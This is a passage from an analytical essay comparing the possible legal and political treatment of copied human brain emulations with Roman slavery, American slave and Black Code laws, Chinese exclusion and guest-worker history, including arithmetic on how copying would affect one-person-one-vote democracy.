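No legislature has yet had to decide what an emulated worker may own, what status her copies have, or what happens to her when she has no job. Legislators and judges have decided similar questions about slaves, freed slaves and migrants, usually under pressure from people who stood to gain from the answer. Their decisions are a guide to the treatment of emulated people only where the same pressures would still apply when owners can copy and pause workers.

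### Roman slaves with money of their own

Roman slaves could legally own nothing, but many ran shops, workshops and even banks. The master gave them a fund called a *peculium*, which might include cash, tools, animals or other slaves. The fund belonged to the master, but the slave traded with it and often saved some of the profit.

The arrangement also limited what the master could lose. Zwalve's *Callistus's Case* describes a man who had contracted with a slave and in AD 222 asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue the owner for the whole debt. The owner maintained that he owed no more than the peculium contained. That was the usual rule, but an owner who had ordered the deal or put the slave in charge of the business could be liable for the whole debt.

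Historians disagree about how many slaves bought their freedom with this money. In the 1970s Géza Alföldy and Keith Hopkins independently argued that the practice was widespread. Hopkins had found more than seventy mentions of it in the Roman law codes, though he admitted that counting mentions was risky. Keith Bradley thought that many slaves needed the fund just to live on. Roth (2010), in *Peculium, freedom, citizenship*, reviews the dispute and argues from the legal texts that slaves freed during their master's lifetime typically paid him out of the fund. According to Hopkins, masters agreed because the hope of freedom made slaves work harder and the price they paid covered a younger replacement, so freeing individual slaves helped to keep slavery going.

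The best outcome for a freed Roman slave was citizenship, which Roth describes as a rarer prize than freedom itself. Even a freedman who became a citizen could not hold high office, and he owed his former master respect and often an agreed number of days' work. Slaves freed less formally became Junian Latins, a rank created by a law of 17 BC or AD 19. The fifth-century Christian writer Salvian described such people as living free and dying as slaves. They were free during their lives but could not make a will, and when they died their property went back to the former master as if it had always been a peculium, the property a master allowed a slave to manage.

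An owner could treat Ruth's copy much the same way. Suppose a shipping firm pays $13 an hour for her work. Running her costs $2, her owner takes $10, and he lets her save $1. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she saves $2,000 while he makes $20,000. If he sets the price of her freedom at ten years' profit, or $200,000, she will need 100 years to save that much.

A copy's owner might well ask for less in return for freeing her than a Roman master would have, because he can replace her that afternoon for almost nothing, whereas the master had to buy another slave. But he would fear competition. A freed copy could start copies of herself and undercut the ones he still owns, so he would probably make her promise never to do so. Roman masters had a similar worry. The jurist Scaevola, asked whether a clothes dealer's freedman could open the same business in the same place against his former master's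 wishes, saw no reason why not, provided that it did the former master no harm.

A legislature could also revive the Junian rank almost unchanged. An emulated person would be free while she ran, and her savings would pass to her former owner when she stopped. The law would need a rule on whether a ten-year pause counts as stopping.

The Roman comparison is weakest on bargaining power. Masters offered the fund because they could not watch a slave trading in a distant port. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, argue that slave-run businesses stayed small partly because owners had trouble supervising them and lenders had trouble judging whether the slave could repay. An emulated person's owner could inspect her records every hour or test an offer on a spare copy, so he could get good work from her while giving her less. Silver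 (2016), in *At the base of Rome's peculium economy*, doubts that the fund explains why people enslaved by force worked well without supervision. If he is right, Rome is a better guide to copies whose originals agreed to the arrangement than to stolen copies.

A freedman's family could also rise in status, because children born after he became free were freeborn and did not inherit the restrictions on him. A copy of a freed copy would be another adult who remembered having been a slave, and the law would have to specify whether she was free.

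### Slavery by descent

In 1662 Virginia passed a law that gave children their mother's status, free or enslaved. Under English common law a child normally took the father's status, so the child of an Englishman and an enslaved woman had a claim to be free. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* includes the text of the act and notes that it let owners reproduce their own labour force. Five years later the assembly added that baptism did not free a slave.

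The historian Jennifer Morgan argues that Atlantic slavery depended on this idea of inheritance. In *Partus sequitur ventrem* (2018), whose title is Latin for "the offspring follows the womb", she argues that the Virginians were writing down a principle that slave markets and probate courts already applied. According to the excerpt of her article at Mixed Race Studies, they had in mind the case of Elizabeth Key, the daughter of an English planter and an African woman, who sued for her freedom and won in 1656.

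Legislators could choose among several rules for copies. If a copy takes the status of the original, almost every copy is free, because the people who were scanned were free. If she takes the status of whatever she was copied from, one owned copy can lead to any number of other owned copies. If she belongs to whoever owns the computer, a thief's copy of a free woman is his property until the law takes her away from him. Virginia's choice suggests that owners would press for the second rule. Key's case suggests that if an emulated person persuaded a judge that she was free because Ruth had been free, legislators might pass a statute to stop others from winning the same way. This is an inference from one colony whose lawmakers included slaveholders, and a legislature with few owners might choose differently.

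Owners of copies would also add workers much faster than slaveholders did. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, yet the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mostly through births, doubling about every 29 years. The owner of one copy could have two within minutes, because no woman would have to bear or raise a child for him.

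But unlike a child born into slavery under the 1662 act, Ruth's copy would remember sixty-eight years of freedom. In that respect she is more like Solomon Northup, a free man from New York whom kidnappers drugged in Washington in 1841 and sold into slavery in Louisiana. He spent twelve years there before a lawyer who had known him arrived from New York with documents. When the slave dealer came to trial in Washington, the court would not let Northup testify against a white man. A court might also refuse to let Ruth's copy testify, and her documents would help her less than Northup's helped him, because they would include Ruth's death certificate.

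### What freedom was worth in Mississippi

After slavery ended, southern states still limited what freed people could do. Teaching American History's *Black Codes of Mississippi* recounts that the state's elections in October 1865 brought many former Confederates into office. Within weeks they passed the first of the Black Codes, which governed the work and movements of former slaves. According to the Mississippi Encyclopedia's *Black Codes*, the committee that drafted Mississippi's laws warned that they might "seem rigid and stringent", and other southern states quickly passed their own.

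The codes did grant some rights. Mississippi's code, reproduced in Digital History's *Mississippi Black Code (1865)*, let freed people sue, be sued and own personal property on the same terms as white people. But the same section forbade them to rent land outside incorporated towns, which in a farming state kept most of them from working for themselves. Other sections allowed an employer to have a worker arrested for leaving before the contract ended, and made the worker forfeit the wages already earned that year.

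The American Yawp's *Mississippi Black Code, 1865* explains that freed people had to carry papers showing that they had work. Under the vagrancy law, anyone without them risked arrest and a fine of up to 50 dollars. The sheriff could hire out those who did not pay to whoever, including a former owner, would cover the fine in return for the shortest period of labour. The apprenticeship law, as given in Sage American History's *Louisiana & Mississippi Black Codes*, required officials to report Black orphans under eighteen to the courts twice a year. The courts could then bind them to a master, with preference given to former owners.

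Historians such as Eric Foner, in *Reconstruction* (1988), explain the Black Codes mainly as planters' attempt to secure a labour force without slavery. The codes let freed people choose an employer but made it very hard for them to go without one.

Emulated people would be more exposed to laws of this kind because they can exist only on hardware. Suppose Ruth's copy is legally free, but the law lets emulated people rent computers only from licensed data centres and makes it an offence to run without paying. She costs $16 a day to run. She loses her job, and after thirty days she owes $480. An employer pays the bill, and she must work for him until she has repaid it. If wages have fallen to the running cost, eight hours at $2 an hour earn her $16, which covers only that day's running cost, so she can reduce the debt only by working longer hours. By comparison, a Mississippi labourer on $10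 a month would have worked off a $50 fine in five months.

Such a law would not have to mention emulated people. Mississippi's 1865 apprenticeship and vagrancy laws named "freedmen, free Negroes, and mulattoes", although Oxford University Press' *Selected Statues from the Mississippi Black Code (1865)* calls them outwardly colour-blind. But southern states later used vagrancy laws that did not mention race, and these had the same effect. A rule that every running program must have a solvent sponsor would look like routine data-centre administration.

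Federal intervention and competition for workers weakened the Black Codes, and emulated people might benefit from neither. Bartels, in *Black Code of Mississippi (25 November 1865)*, describes how Congress put the southern states under military rule in 1867 and imposed federal protections. The federal government had the troops to overrule the states. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Competition and Coercion* (1977) that planters also undermined such laws, because labour was scarce and they lured workers away from one another. Employers would not need to compete for an emulated worker in this way if they could start another copy of her.

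### How wage competition became exclusion

Many Chinese migrants came to California during the gold rush of the 1850s. Many had borrowed the fare and repaid it from their wages, much as a copy made on credit would repay the price of her computer. In the 1860s the Central Pacific Railroad hired more than 10,000 of them to build its line through the Sierra Nevada. By common estimates, they cost the company about a third less than white labourers, largely because they had to buy their own food. In June 1867 thousands of them went on strike for equal pay and shorter hours. The company stopped their food deliveries, and the strike collapsed within about a week. A strike by emulated workers would be even easier to break, because whoever runs the hardware can halt them immediately.

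Opposition to Chinese immigrants grew during the depression of the 1870s. The Workingmen's Party of California, founded in 1877, campaigned under the slogan "The Chinese must go!", and the state constitution of 1879 banned corporations from employing Chinese workers. In 1882 Congress suspended the immigration of Chinese labourers for ten years and barred Chinese people already in the country from becoming citizens. It renewed the ban repeatedly and repealed it only in 1943. Chinese workers who stayed were still attacked after the ban began. In 1885 white miners at Rock Springs, Wyoming, killed 28 Chinese miners in a dispute that began over who would work the best seams.

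Historians disagree about who was responsible for Chinese exclusion in the United States. Alexander Saxton, in *The Indispensable Enemy* (1971), emphasised the labour movement in California, where hostility to the Chinese held members together. Andrew Gyory, in *Closing the Gate* (1998), blamed national politicians who wanted western votes in close elections. Only about 105,000 Chinese people lived in the United States in 1880, or 0.2 per cent of the population, so most Americans who supported exclusion had never competed with a Chinese worker for a job. If Gyory is right, politicians could win votes by campaigning against emulated workers even while there are very few of them.

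Exclusion may not even have helped the workers who demanded it. The economists Joe Long, Carlo Medici, Nancy Qian and Marco Tabellini estimated in 2024 that exclusion slowed growth in the western states until at least 1940 and left white workers there in worse jobs.

### Bonacich's split labour market

In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism* (1972), the sociologist Edna Bonacich proposed a general explanation of such conflicts. She calls a labour market "split" when employers can hire one group much more cheaply than another for the same work.

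1. Two groups differ in what they cost an employer, counting wages along with recruitment, housing and the risk of strikes.
2. The difference comes from the groups' resources and motives. Poor migrants with no political backing accept less, as do people who plan to earn a certain sum and go home. Employers do not set the lower price because of race, though race often coincides with these circumstances.
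3. Employers try to replace the expensive workers with the cheap ones.
4. The expensive workers resist. If they have enough political power, they either keep the cheap group out altogether (exclusion) or confine it to certain jobs (caste).

Exclusion and caste are both victories for better-paid workers, since either stops lower-paid workers from undercutting them. The Chinese Exclusion Act is the standard American example of exclusion, and South Africa's gold mines are an example of caste. When the mine owners tried to replace white miners with cheaper Black ones in 1922, the white miners staged an armed revolt, which the government crushed. Four years later, a new government backed by white labour passed a law that barred Black workers from skilled jobs.

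A research guide from the publisher EBSCO adds a third option to exclusion and caste: making both groups of workers cost the same to employ. Bonacich thought that US labour laws of the 1930s did this and encouraged unions to admit Black workers.

The three parties here would be biological workers, emulated workers and employers. In the earlier example, a biological bookkeeper earns $40 an hour and an emulated one costs $2 an hour to run.

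| Outcome | Biological bookkeepers | Emulated bookkeepers | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Their wage falls towards $2 | They work for about $2 | They hire the cheapest labour |
| Exclusion | They keep about $40 | They have no legal work and may not be able to run | They pay $40 |
| Caste | They keep about $40 in reserved posts, such as signing accounts | They do the rest of the work for about $2 | They save on part of the work |
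| Equal labour costs | They keep most of their wage | They find work only where they are faster or better | They pay the same for either |

The theory suggests that biological workers would fight hard, since a twentyfold difference in cost is far larger than the one that divided railway workers. They would also have votes, at least at first. But exclusion would be difficult to enforce, because an emulated bookkeeper in another country could send her accounts over a cable without passing an inspector, as steamship passengers had to in San Francisco. A government would have to ban the purchase of her work, and many biological people would oppose the ban because they owned shares in the firms that bought it. Caste therefore seems the likelier result in office work, with a biological person signing every document an emulated person prepares. This is an inference from a theory of migrants' wages,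 and it would fail if employers displaced biological workers before those workers had organised.

If emulated and human workers both cost $40 an hour, few employers would have a reason to choose an emulated one, even though equal labour costs sound like the fairest solution. White unions in South Africa supported equal pay because it gave employers less reason to hire Black workers instead of white ones. Unions and rising expectations can narrow the pay gap between migrants and natives over time. But the gap between biological and emulated workers would come from the price of electricity and hardware, so an emulated workers' union could close it only if it could stop everyone else from starting copies.

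Bonilla-Silva objects in *Rethinking Racism* that Bonacich treats class as the real cause of racial conflict and racism as its product. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues give this objection some support, because participants denied that robots had minds although no robot had threatened their jobs. If such judgements arise independently of competition for jobs, raising emulated workers' pay would not be enough to end their exclusion. The Black Codes also fit Bonacich's theory poorly, because employers wrote them to keep cheap labour available, with little help from better-paid workers.

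People who do lose wages may be defending their status as well as their pay. W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in *Black Reconstruction* (1935) that poor white workers received "a sort of public and psychological wage", a higher standing than any Black person. Emulated people could give biological workers a similar status. A clerk whose pay had fallen by half could still take comfort in being able to vote and having a living body. Popular writing about robots also compares them to migrants. Glass Bead quotes the chess master David Levy, who predicted in 2007 that lifelike robots would seem like "hordes of people from a hitherto-unknown and far-off land", and campaigners against the Chinese also spoke of hordes.

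### Social death and living relatives

The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared sixty-six slaveholding societies for his book *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). He defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means losing every claim that comes with birth, including claims to parents, ancestors and children. Such a person is socially dead, because the community recognises only her tie to her master. Patterson concluded that legal ownership did not set slaves apart, since people in many societies have held property rights in wives, servants or even athletes.

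The concept fits Ruth's copy even though her husband and daughter are alive and remember her. Patterson never claimed that slaves had no families or did not love them. Enslaved Americans married, raised children and mourned their dead, but the law gave these ties no force, so an owner could legally sell a man away from his wife. Ruth's copy would be in the same position. Under Idaho's present law she has no marriage and no claim on her daughter, who might even inherit her, and whoever owned her would decide how long her husband could visit.

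Patterson's account of domination fits Ruth's copy uncomfortably well. He argued that slavery usually began as a substitute for death. A captor spared a prisoner of war, but only for as long as the prisoner obeyed. Ruth's copy runs because Ruth died, and she keeps running only while somebody pays. American judges were open about how much power slavery required. In *State v. Mann* (1829), the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled that a man had committed no crime when he shot Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired, as she ran from a punishment. Justice Thomas Ruffin wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute". A firm that rents Ruth's copy could have much the same power over her, though the copy's owner might sue for the damage.

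Dishonour is more doubtful, because a copy of a much-loved composer might receive applause and fan mail while her owner kept the royalties. Patterson addresses similar cases in his reply to critics in Bodel and Scheidel's *On human bondage* (2017). He argues that the sultan's elite slaves, who commanded armies, exercised only their master's power and received honour meant for him. Other contributors to the book disagree. The composer's copy would test his argument, because the applause would be for music that her original had written when she was free.

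The greatest difference is the relatives' legal and social standing. The mother of an enslaved child was usually a slave too and had no standing from which to protest. Ruth's daughter is a citizen who can vote, hire a lawyer and talk to journalists. If she accepts the copy as her mother, the copy has an advocate of a kind few slaves had, though Northup had friends in New York. If she does not, or if she prefers the inheritance, the copy is close to socially dead even though her family lives ten minutes from the data centre. An owner could also delete the copy's memories of her husband and daughter, which no slaveholder could do. An emulated person could therefore suffer social death, and whether that happened would depend largely on the family's reaction.

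Historians have criticised the concept of social death. Brown, in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* (2009), argues that Patterson distilled an abstract type and that later writers mistook it for a description of how slaves lived. Brown begins with the death of a woman aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. The other captives had admired her for her songs and speeches, and the crew drove the women below before they could finish mourning her. The women protested so fiercely that the captain, afraid of a revolt, let several of them back on deck to see her body go into the water. The captives had formed a community and won a concession from their captors, even though the law counted them as socially dead.

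Brown's argument is a reason not to imagine emulated people only as victims. Copies of the same woman might organise more easily than strangers on a ship, since they share her memories and probably her grievances. But the women of the *Hudibras* could frighten the captain because he could not silence them without a fight, and an owner who can pause every copy at once has less to fear.

Patterson thinks that social death can outlast the law that created it. In his 2017 reply he argues that it continued in the southern states under segregation. He cites research by Douglas Blackmon showing that, as late as the 1940s, officials arrested legally free young Black men on invented vagrancy charges and companies used them as forced labour. A law recognising emulated people as persons might likewise be slow to change their treatment.

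### Objections to the comparison

Many people find it offensive to compare software with slaves. *Sex Robot Matters*, a 2016 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, objects to arguments that link the rights of machines to the history of human slavery. Slaves were people, not the living tools Aristotle claimed they were, which is why they resisted and their masters had to use force. Comparing a machine to them repeats Aristotle's confusion of people with tools, this time by treating a tool as a person. The objection is especially strong if the emulated person is one of Egan's dying millionaires, who would be using other people's suffering to defend his own comfort.

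The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people should build only machines to which they owe nothing, since they will inevitably own what they build. She assumed everyone agreed that humans could not be slaves, so the title would stress how unlike humans robots are. In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she stopped using the line in talks because nobody can say "slave" without invoking the history of human slavery. She also regards the artificial people of *Blade Runner* as modified clones, not robots, and says that owning them would be unethical and would permanently damage them. Emulated people seem to belong with the clones, because their minds are taken from human brains.

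Specific comparisons partly answer this objection. The claim that a vagrancy law could trap an emulated person as it trapped freed people in Mississippi is about how a law works. It does not imply that the two groups suffer equally, and it can be wrong without insulting anyone. Phrases like "digital slavery" imply much more without explaining as much about how emulated people could be trapped.

Another objection is that the comparison assumes, without proof, that emulated people are conscious. Everybody in the historical cases was a human being, but if Ruth's copy feels nothing, she is not a slave. A common reply is that slaveholders also denied the humanity of the people they owned. That is a bad argument on its own, because the slaveholders' doubt could be self-serving and the doubt about software still correct. Slaveholders also had little excuse for their doubt, since their own courts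 tried slaves for murder and theft, which makes sense only if the accused can understand a law. People who doubt that software is conscious have better reasons, such as Searle's and Tononi's.

If copies are persons, treating them as property wrongs them much as slavery wronged enslaved people. But history can help forecast the rules for copies without settling whether they are persons, because the incentives are the same in both cases. An owner profits from a rule that gives him ownership of any copies made from his copy, whether or not they can feel, and bookkeepers who compete with the copies lose wages either way.

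Some philosophers would accept servants with minds if the servants wanted to serve. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends designing intelligent robots to want this and denies that it would be slavery. His defence is hard to extend to Ruth's copy, because she inherited Ruth's wishes and Ruth had other plans. Her owner could edit her until she loved the work, but that would override the wishes she already had. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that people who create a mind may owe it more than they owe a stranger, as parents owe more to their children. Slaveholders, by contrast, usually claimed that slaves owed their masters gratitude.

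The hardest objection to answer is that copying, pausing and deletion have no precedent. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that moral intuitions formed in a world without artificial minds may break down when people apply them to very strange ones, and lessons from history could fail in the same way. Several of the mechanisms above depended on workers who were scarce and could not be switched off. Roman masters shared profits with slaves they could not supervise, and planters in Mississippi outbid one another for labour.

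Escape would be very different for an emulated worker than it was for a slave. A slave who reached Canada was free, and her owner had lost her. If Ruth's copy smuggled a duplicate of herself out of the data centre, one of them would be free and the other would still be at her desk, and both would remember planning the escape. The owner would have lost only his monopoly on her, and he could punish the one who remained.

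## Votes and citizenship for people who can be copied

If a legislature freed Ruth's copy and everyone copied from her, it would still have to decide how many votes they should have in total. Democracies give each adult citizen one vote, but they have never had to apply that rule to someone who could become two citizens in an afternoon.

### Eight doublings

A hypothetical country has 10 million voters, of whom 9.95 million are biological and 50,000 are emulated people, each from a different original. Every new copy gets a vote. If every emulated person, including the copies, starts one new copy per round, the group has 50,000 × 2ⁿ votes after n rounds.

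| Doublings | Emulated voters | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 800,000 | 7% |
| 6 | 3.2 million | 24% |
| 7 | 6.4 million | 39% |
| 8 | 12.8 million | 56% |

A smaller group would need only a little longer. One person's copies would outnumber the other 9,999,999 people after 24 doublings. A party could run 12.8 million supporters for polling day alone and delete them the next morning. At the earlier running cost of $16 a day, this would cost about $205 million.

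Copies might not all vote the same way, because they start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. But a party could choose which voter to copy, and would presumably pick a supporter who was unlikely to change her mind.

So a country can't keep both equal votes and free copying without some further rule. It could decide that equal votes don't matter. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulated people, did not feel inconvenienced by having no power over Google, and so saw no reason to treat government differently. But the commenter can stop using Google, which has no way to pause them. An emulated person without a vote would have much more trouble escaping a government that controls her hardware.

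### Five possible rules

| Rule | Emulated votes after eight doublings | Share | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one original share a vote | 50,000 | 0.5% | People who don't copy themselves |
| New copies wait eighteen years | 50,000, later 12.8 million | 0.5%, later 56% | Groups that can afford to wait |
| Each original may have one extra copy | 100,000 | 1% | The biological majority |
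| Emulated people elect a separate chamber | 12.8 million, in that chamber only | One chamber of two | Whoever benefits from existing law |
| Emulated people have no vote | None | 0% | Owners and biological workers |

Under the shared vote, each original has 256 copies after eight doublings, and each copy has 1/256 of a vote. This is fair to everyone else, but copies may lose power because of what somebody else decides. If Ruth's employer starts 255 more of her for the tax season, she loses almost all of her vote, and a hostile party could copy her just to weaken it. A party could evade the rule by paying more people to have their brains scanned, since each new original brings a whole vote. It could also disguise copies as different people by changing traits that don't affect their politics, such as a favourite colour.

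The shared vote also leaves the dead in the electorate. Suppose a country has 10 million biological voters, 100,000 of them die each year, the same number of young people replace them, and a company emulates everyone who dies. After a century, emulated people would have as many votes as biological people, even if nobody had ever made a second copy.

A waiting period only delays the problem, and its effect depends on how the law measures time. If the law counts calendar years, a party can store millions of files and start them eighteen years later. If it counts the years a copy has experienced, a copy who runs 1,000 times faster than a human qualifies in less than a week. A stricter law could require eighteen calendar years of running at human speed, which would cost about $105,000 per copy, but copies who earned enough to cover that would cost the party nothing. An employer who feared emulated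 voters would also have a reason to delete each copy shortly before she could vote.

Limiting copying would keep votes equal. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest either permits under a quota or a bond large enough to pay for the new mind's needs. A bond would favour the rich: if it were $195,000, roughly the cost of keeping an emulated bookkeeper running indefinitely, a billionaire could create about 5,000 voters, enough to swing a close local election. Enforcing a limit would mean searching private computers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, imagine a digital inspector who sees everything on a computer, reports whether there is criminal activity and then discards her memory of the visit, but these inspections couldn't stop people from making copies abroad.

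If emulated and biological people elect separate chambers, and both chambers must approve a law, emulated people can't outvote biological people by copying themselves. At the start, though, the vote of each of the 50,000 emulated people would have 199 times the weight of a biological person's. Emulated people could also still gain votes within their own chamber by copying. If half of the 50,000 doubled their number eight times and the other half refused to copy, those who refused would have 0.4 per cent of that chamber's votes. And because each chamber can block change, biological voters could keep any law that already treated emulated people as property. A rich man with a living body and an emulated copy might be able to vote for both chambers.

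Denying emulated people the vote is the easiest rule to administer, but it would mostly silence those who were already weak. The political philosopher Niko Kolodny, writing about online speech in *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026), argues that equal citizens need equal opportunities for informal influence as well as equal votes. Without a vote, rich emulated people could still fund campaigns, and fast ones could write a thousand letters while a biological voter wrote one. Ruth's copy could do neither if her owner controlled her messages.

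### What Shulman and Bostrom propose

Shulman and Bostrom worry that a majority of digital minds would control taxes, welfare payments and property law as well as elections. A state that pays a basic income of $10,000 to each of 10 million people could pay only about $4,400 to each of 22.75 million from the same budget. Some copies might be able to live on that, but most biological people could not.

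Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules we would accept if humans had the same powers as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change so that elections weren't decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". A person who made duplicates might have to share her vote with them. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

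This lets Shulman and Bostrom restrict copying without giving software minds a lower status than biological ones. They consider two principles of non-discrimination: beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of, and however they came into existence. Many digital minds may differ enough from humans to justify different treatment, but Shulman and Bostrom say that brain emulations do not. They ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A state could not easily defend this privilege by saying that communities may favour their own members, because digital minds who work as administrators or assistants may belong to "our social fabric" more than distant human strangers do.

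In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively claim that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds. They suggest that copies made by illegal mass replication might be given less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make them. They warn that consent is not enough protection, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

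The comparison with humans works best when the person who makes the copies also loses voting power. It works less well if a thief makes 1,000 copies of Ruth. The law would then reduce the copies' political power because of a crime committed against them. The thief might still make the copies for their labour, and would have less reason to fear them as voters.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 2020 paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual who gets more well-being out of resources than a human can, yet gives the number of digital minds as one reason to expect such beings. This inconsistency does not affect the voting arithmetic, since elections add people up anyway. But 12.8 million copies may together have an overwhelming claim even if none of them asks for more than her neighbour has.

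*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that the list of propositions is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and likens it to a declaration of human rights adapted to a world where the declaration's basic categories no longer apply. In the discussion of that comment, a reply apparently from one of the two authors calls the list "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". The criticism is probably fairer about other digital minds than about emulated people, who would start out with a name, an address and political opinions.

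### Counting persons before counting votes

Recent work on AI raises the same difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that digital beings with moral standing should have political representation, but points out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whoever copied fastest. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined digital mind with roughly the mental makeup of a human adult. She lives under laws she can't influence, and the company that built her won't let her develop political views in case they annoy customers. That looks wrong because she has much the same interest in politics as anyone else. *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that some digital minds may have no such interest, but a copy of Ruth would inherit whatever interest Ruth had.

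In *Artificial Persons*, the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of what makes a life good. They argue that an artificial being could meet this test without being able to feel, and would then have a right to equal standing. But they reject simply giving it the same rights as a human. One person, one vote assumes that officials can count persons, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no clear way to count a being that can split and merge at will. They also leave open whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two peoples with separate principles of justice. Their examples are AI agents. Emulated people would probably pass Rawls's test much more easily, but they would be no easier to count if they could split.

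*How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself is one agent or seventeen. Goals are a poor guide, because two instances can behave alike while wanting different things. Counting bodies doesn't help either. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends in the flesh receives an anonymous token for one vote online, however many accounts she has. An emulated person couldn't attend, but if the organisers admitted robot bodies, she could send many and collect a token for each.

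*Personhood for digital minds is good* argues that letting digital persons vote might improve policy because typical voters know much less than AIs, though digital persons could also lobby for favours at everyone else's expense. The argument about knowledge does little to support giving the vote to an emulated clerk, who knows roughly what her original knew.

### People counted for their owners

A country can also count people toward representation without letting them vote. Under the three-fifths clause of the American constitution of 1787, a state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three fifths of its enslaved population. The extra seats gave more power to voters in the slave states, including slaveholders. After the first census, those states had 47 of the 105 seats, compared with about 33 if only free people had counted. The clause also increased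 their share of presidential electors, and many historians think this gave Thomas Jefferson the election of 1800. Southern delegates had wanted to count enslaved people in full, which would have given slaveholders even more power.

Suppose all 12.8 million copies run in one region, where 500,000 biological people live and vote. If each copy counts as three fifths of a person but can't vote, that region gets 46 per cent of the seats with only 5 per cent of the voters. If copies count in full, it gets 58 per cent. The United States still apportions seats by total residents, including children and foreigners who can't vote. A legislature could therefore produce the same result just by telling census officials to include copies.

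Votes for owned copies could be equally dangerous. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that if companies could vote, the people who run them would have several votes each. An owner of copies could likewise gain extra votes by editing their opinions before an election. A secret ballot would offer little protection, because he could run a spare copy of a voter, ask how she planned to vote and then delete the spare. A free copy with 1/256 of a vote would at least cast it for herself, though the fraction may sound as insulting as being counted as three fifths of a person.

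### Metics, guest workers and Walzer's argument

Classical Athens had thousands of free residents called metics, mostly foreigners and freed slaves. They paid a special tax, needed a citizen as sponsor and fought in the city's wars, but they couldn't vote and normally couldn't own land. Their children were metics too. The speechwriter Lysias came from a rich metic family that owned a shield factory. In 404 BC an oligarchic government killed his brother and seized the family's property. Lysias helped pay for the democrats' return, but after they won, an attempt to make him a citizen failed. One of Egan's wealthy Copies could end up in the same position, with money and grateful friends but no secure right to keep his property or stay alive.

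From 1955, West Germany recruited workers from Italy, Turkey and other countries. The government expected them to work for a year or two and go home, so that others could take their places. Employers disliked losing people they had just trained, and in 1964 the government dropped the two-year limit for Turkish workers. About 14 million foreign workers came before recruitment ended in 1973, and about 11 million left. Many of the rest brought their families. Until 2000, a child born in Germany to foreign parents did not become German at birth, however long the parents had lived there.

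Employers' interest in keeping trained workers helped guest workers settle, but it would not help emulated people. A firm could end a copy every evening and start another from the same trained file the next morning. Each copy would already know the job, but none would run long enough to apply for residency or citizenship.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer used guest workers and metics, the resident foreigners of ancient Athens, to argue that a democracy may not keep a permanent class of resident workers outside citizenship. He accepts that a community may largely choose whom to admit, though it has some duty to people in desperate need. But once people live and work in a country, he argues, they are subject to its laws, and a democracy must give them a say in making those laws. He compares citizens who deny them that say to a family ruling over its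 live-in servants, and calls this tyranny. He rejects the defence that guest workers knew the terms when they came, because agreeing to work for a wage does not mean agreeing to be ruled by others for life.

Walzer's argument is stronger for Ruth's copy than for a Turkish welder in Cologne. The welder had agreed to come and could go back to Turkey, while Ruth's copy agreed to nothing before she woke up and has no other country to return to. More of her life also depends on the law, including whether anyone may switch her off. Anyone who thinks she feels nothing will reject this argument, but someone who grants that she has a human mind needs another reason to exclude her.

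However, Walzer doesn't say that a country must admit everyone who wants to work there. Citizens could refuse to let companies start copies at all, or allow a few each year and owe citizenship only to those few. If he is right, societies should solve the voting problem by limiting copying rather than by giving copies votes that count for less. Walzer was writing about migrants, so applying his argument to copies is an inference.

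The two approaches conflict once 12.8 million copies are running illegally. Bostrom and Shulman would consider limiting the copies' political power. On Walzer's argument, the copies are long-term residents who live under the law, so they should get an equal vote no matter who broke the rules. A temporary limit might be a compromise, because Walzer allows a reasonable delay before naturalisation. After that, the biological majority would have to accept becoming a minority, which it seems unlikely to do peacefully.

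Copies who live for eight hours are an even harder case, because Walzer's argument concerns people who stay, and few people think a tourist deserves a vote. If a firm replaced all its long-lived emulated workers with short-lived copies and started a new set each morning, the country would always have a class of these workers, but each of them would exist for only eight hours.

### Which country?

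Walzer also assumes that officials can tell who lives in a country. States usually give nationality to people born on their territory or to citizens' children, and let others apply after some years of residence. None of these rules fits an emulated person very well. If the place where she first runs counts as her birthplace, the company can choose it, as shipowners do when they register their ships in Panama or Liberia. She isn't her original's child. And her program might run in Ireland in the morning and Singapore at night, with a backup in Canada, so even she couldn't tell which country she lives in.

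If emulated people could vote in whichever country housed their server, groups could also choose which country to take over. Iceland has cheap electricity, many data centres and about 270,000 voters. A group of 50,000 emulated people who moved there and got the vote would outnumber the existing voters after doubling three times.

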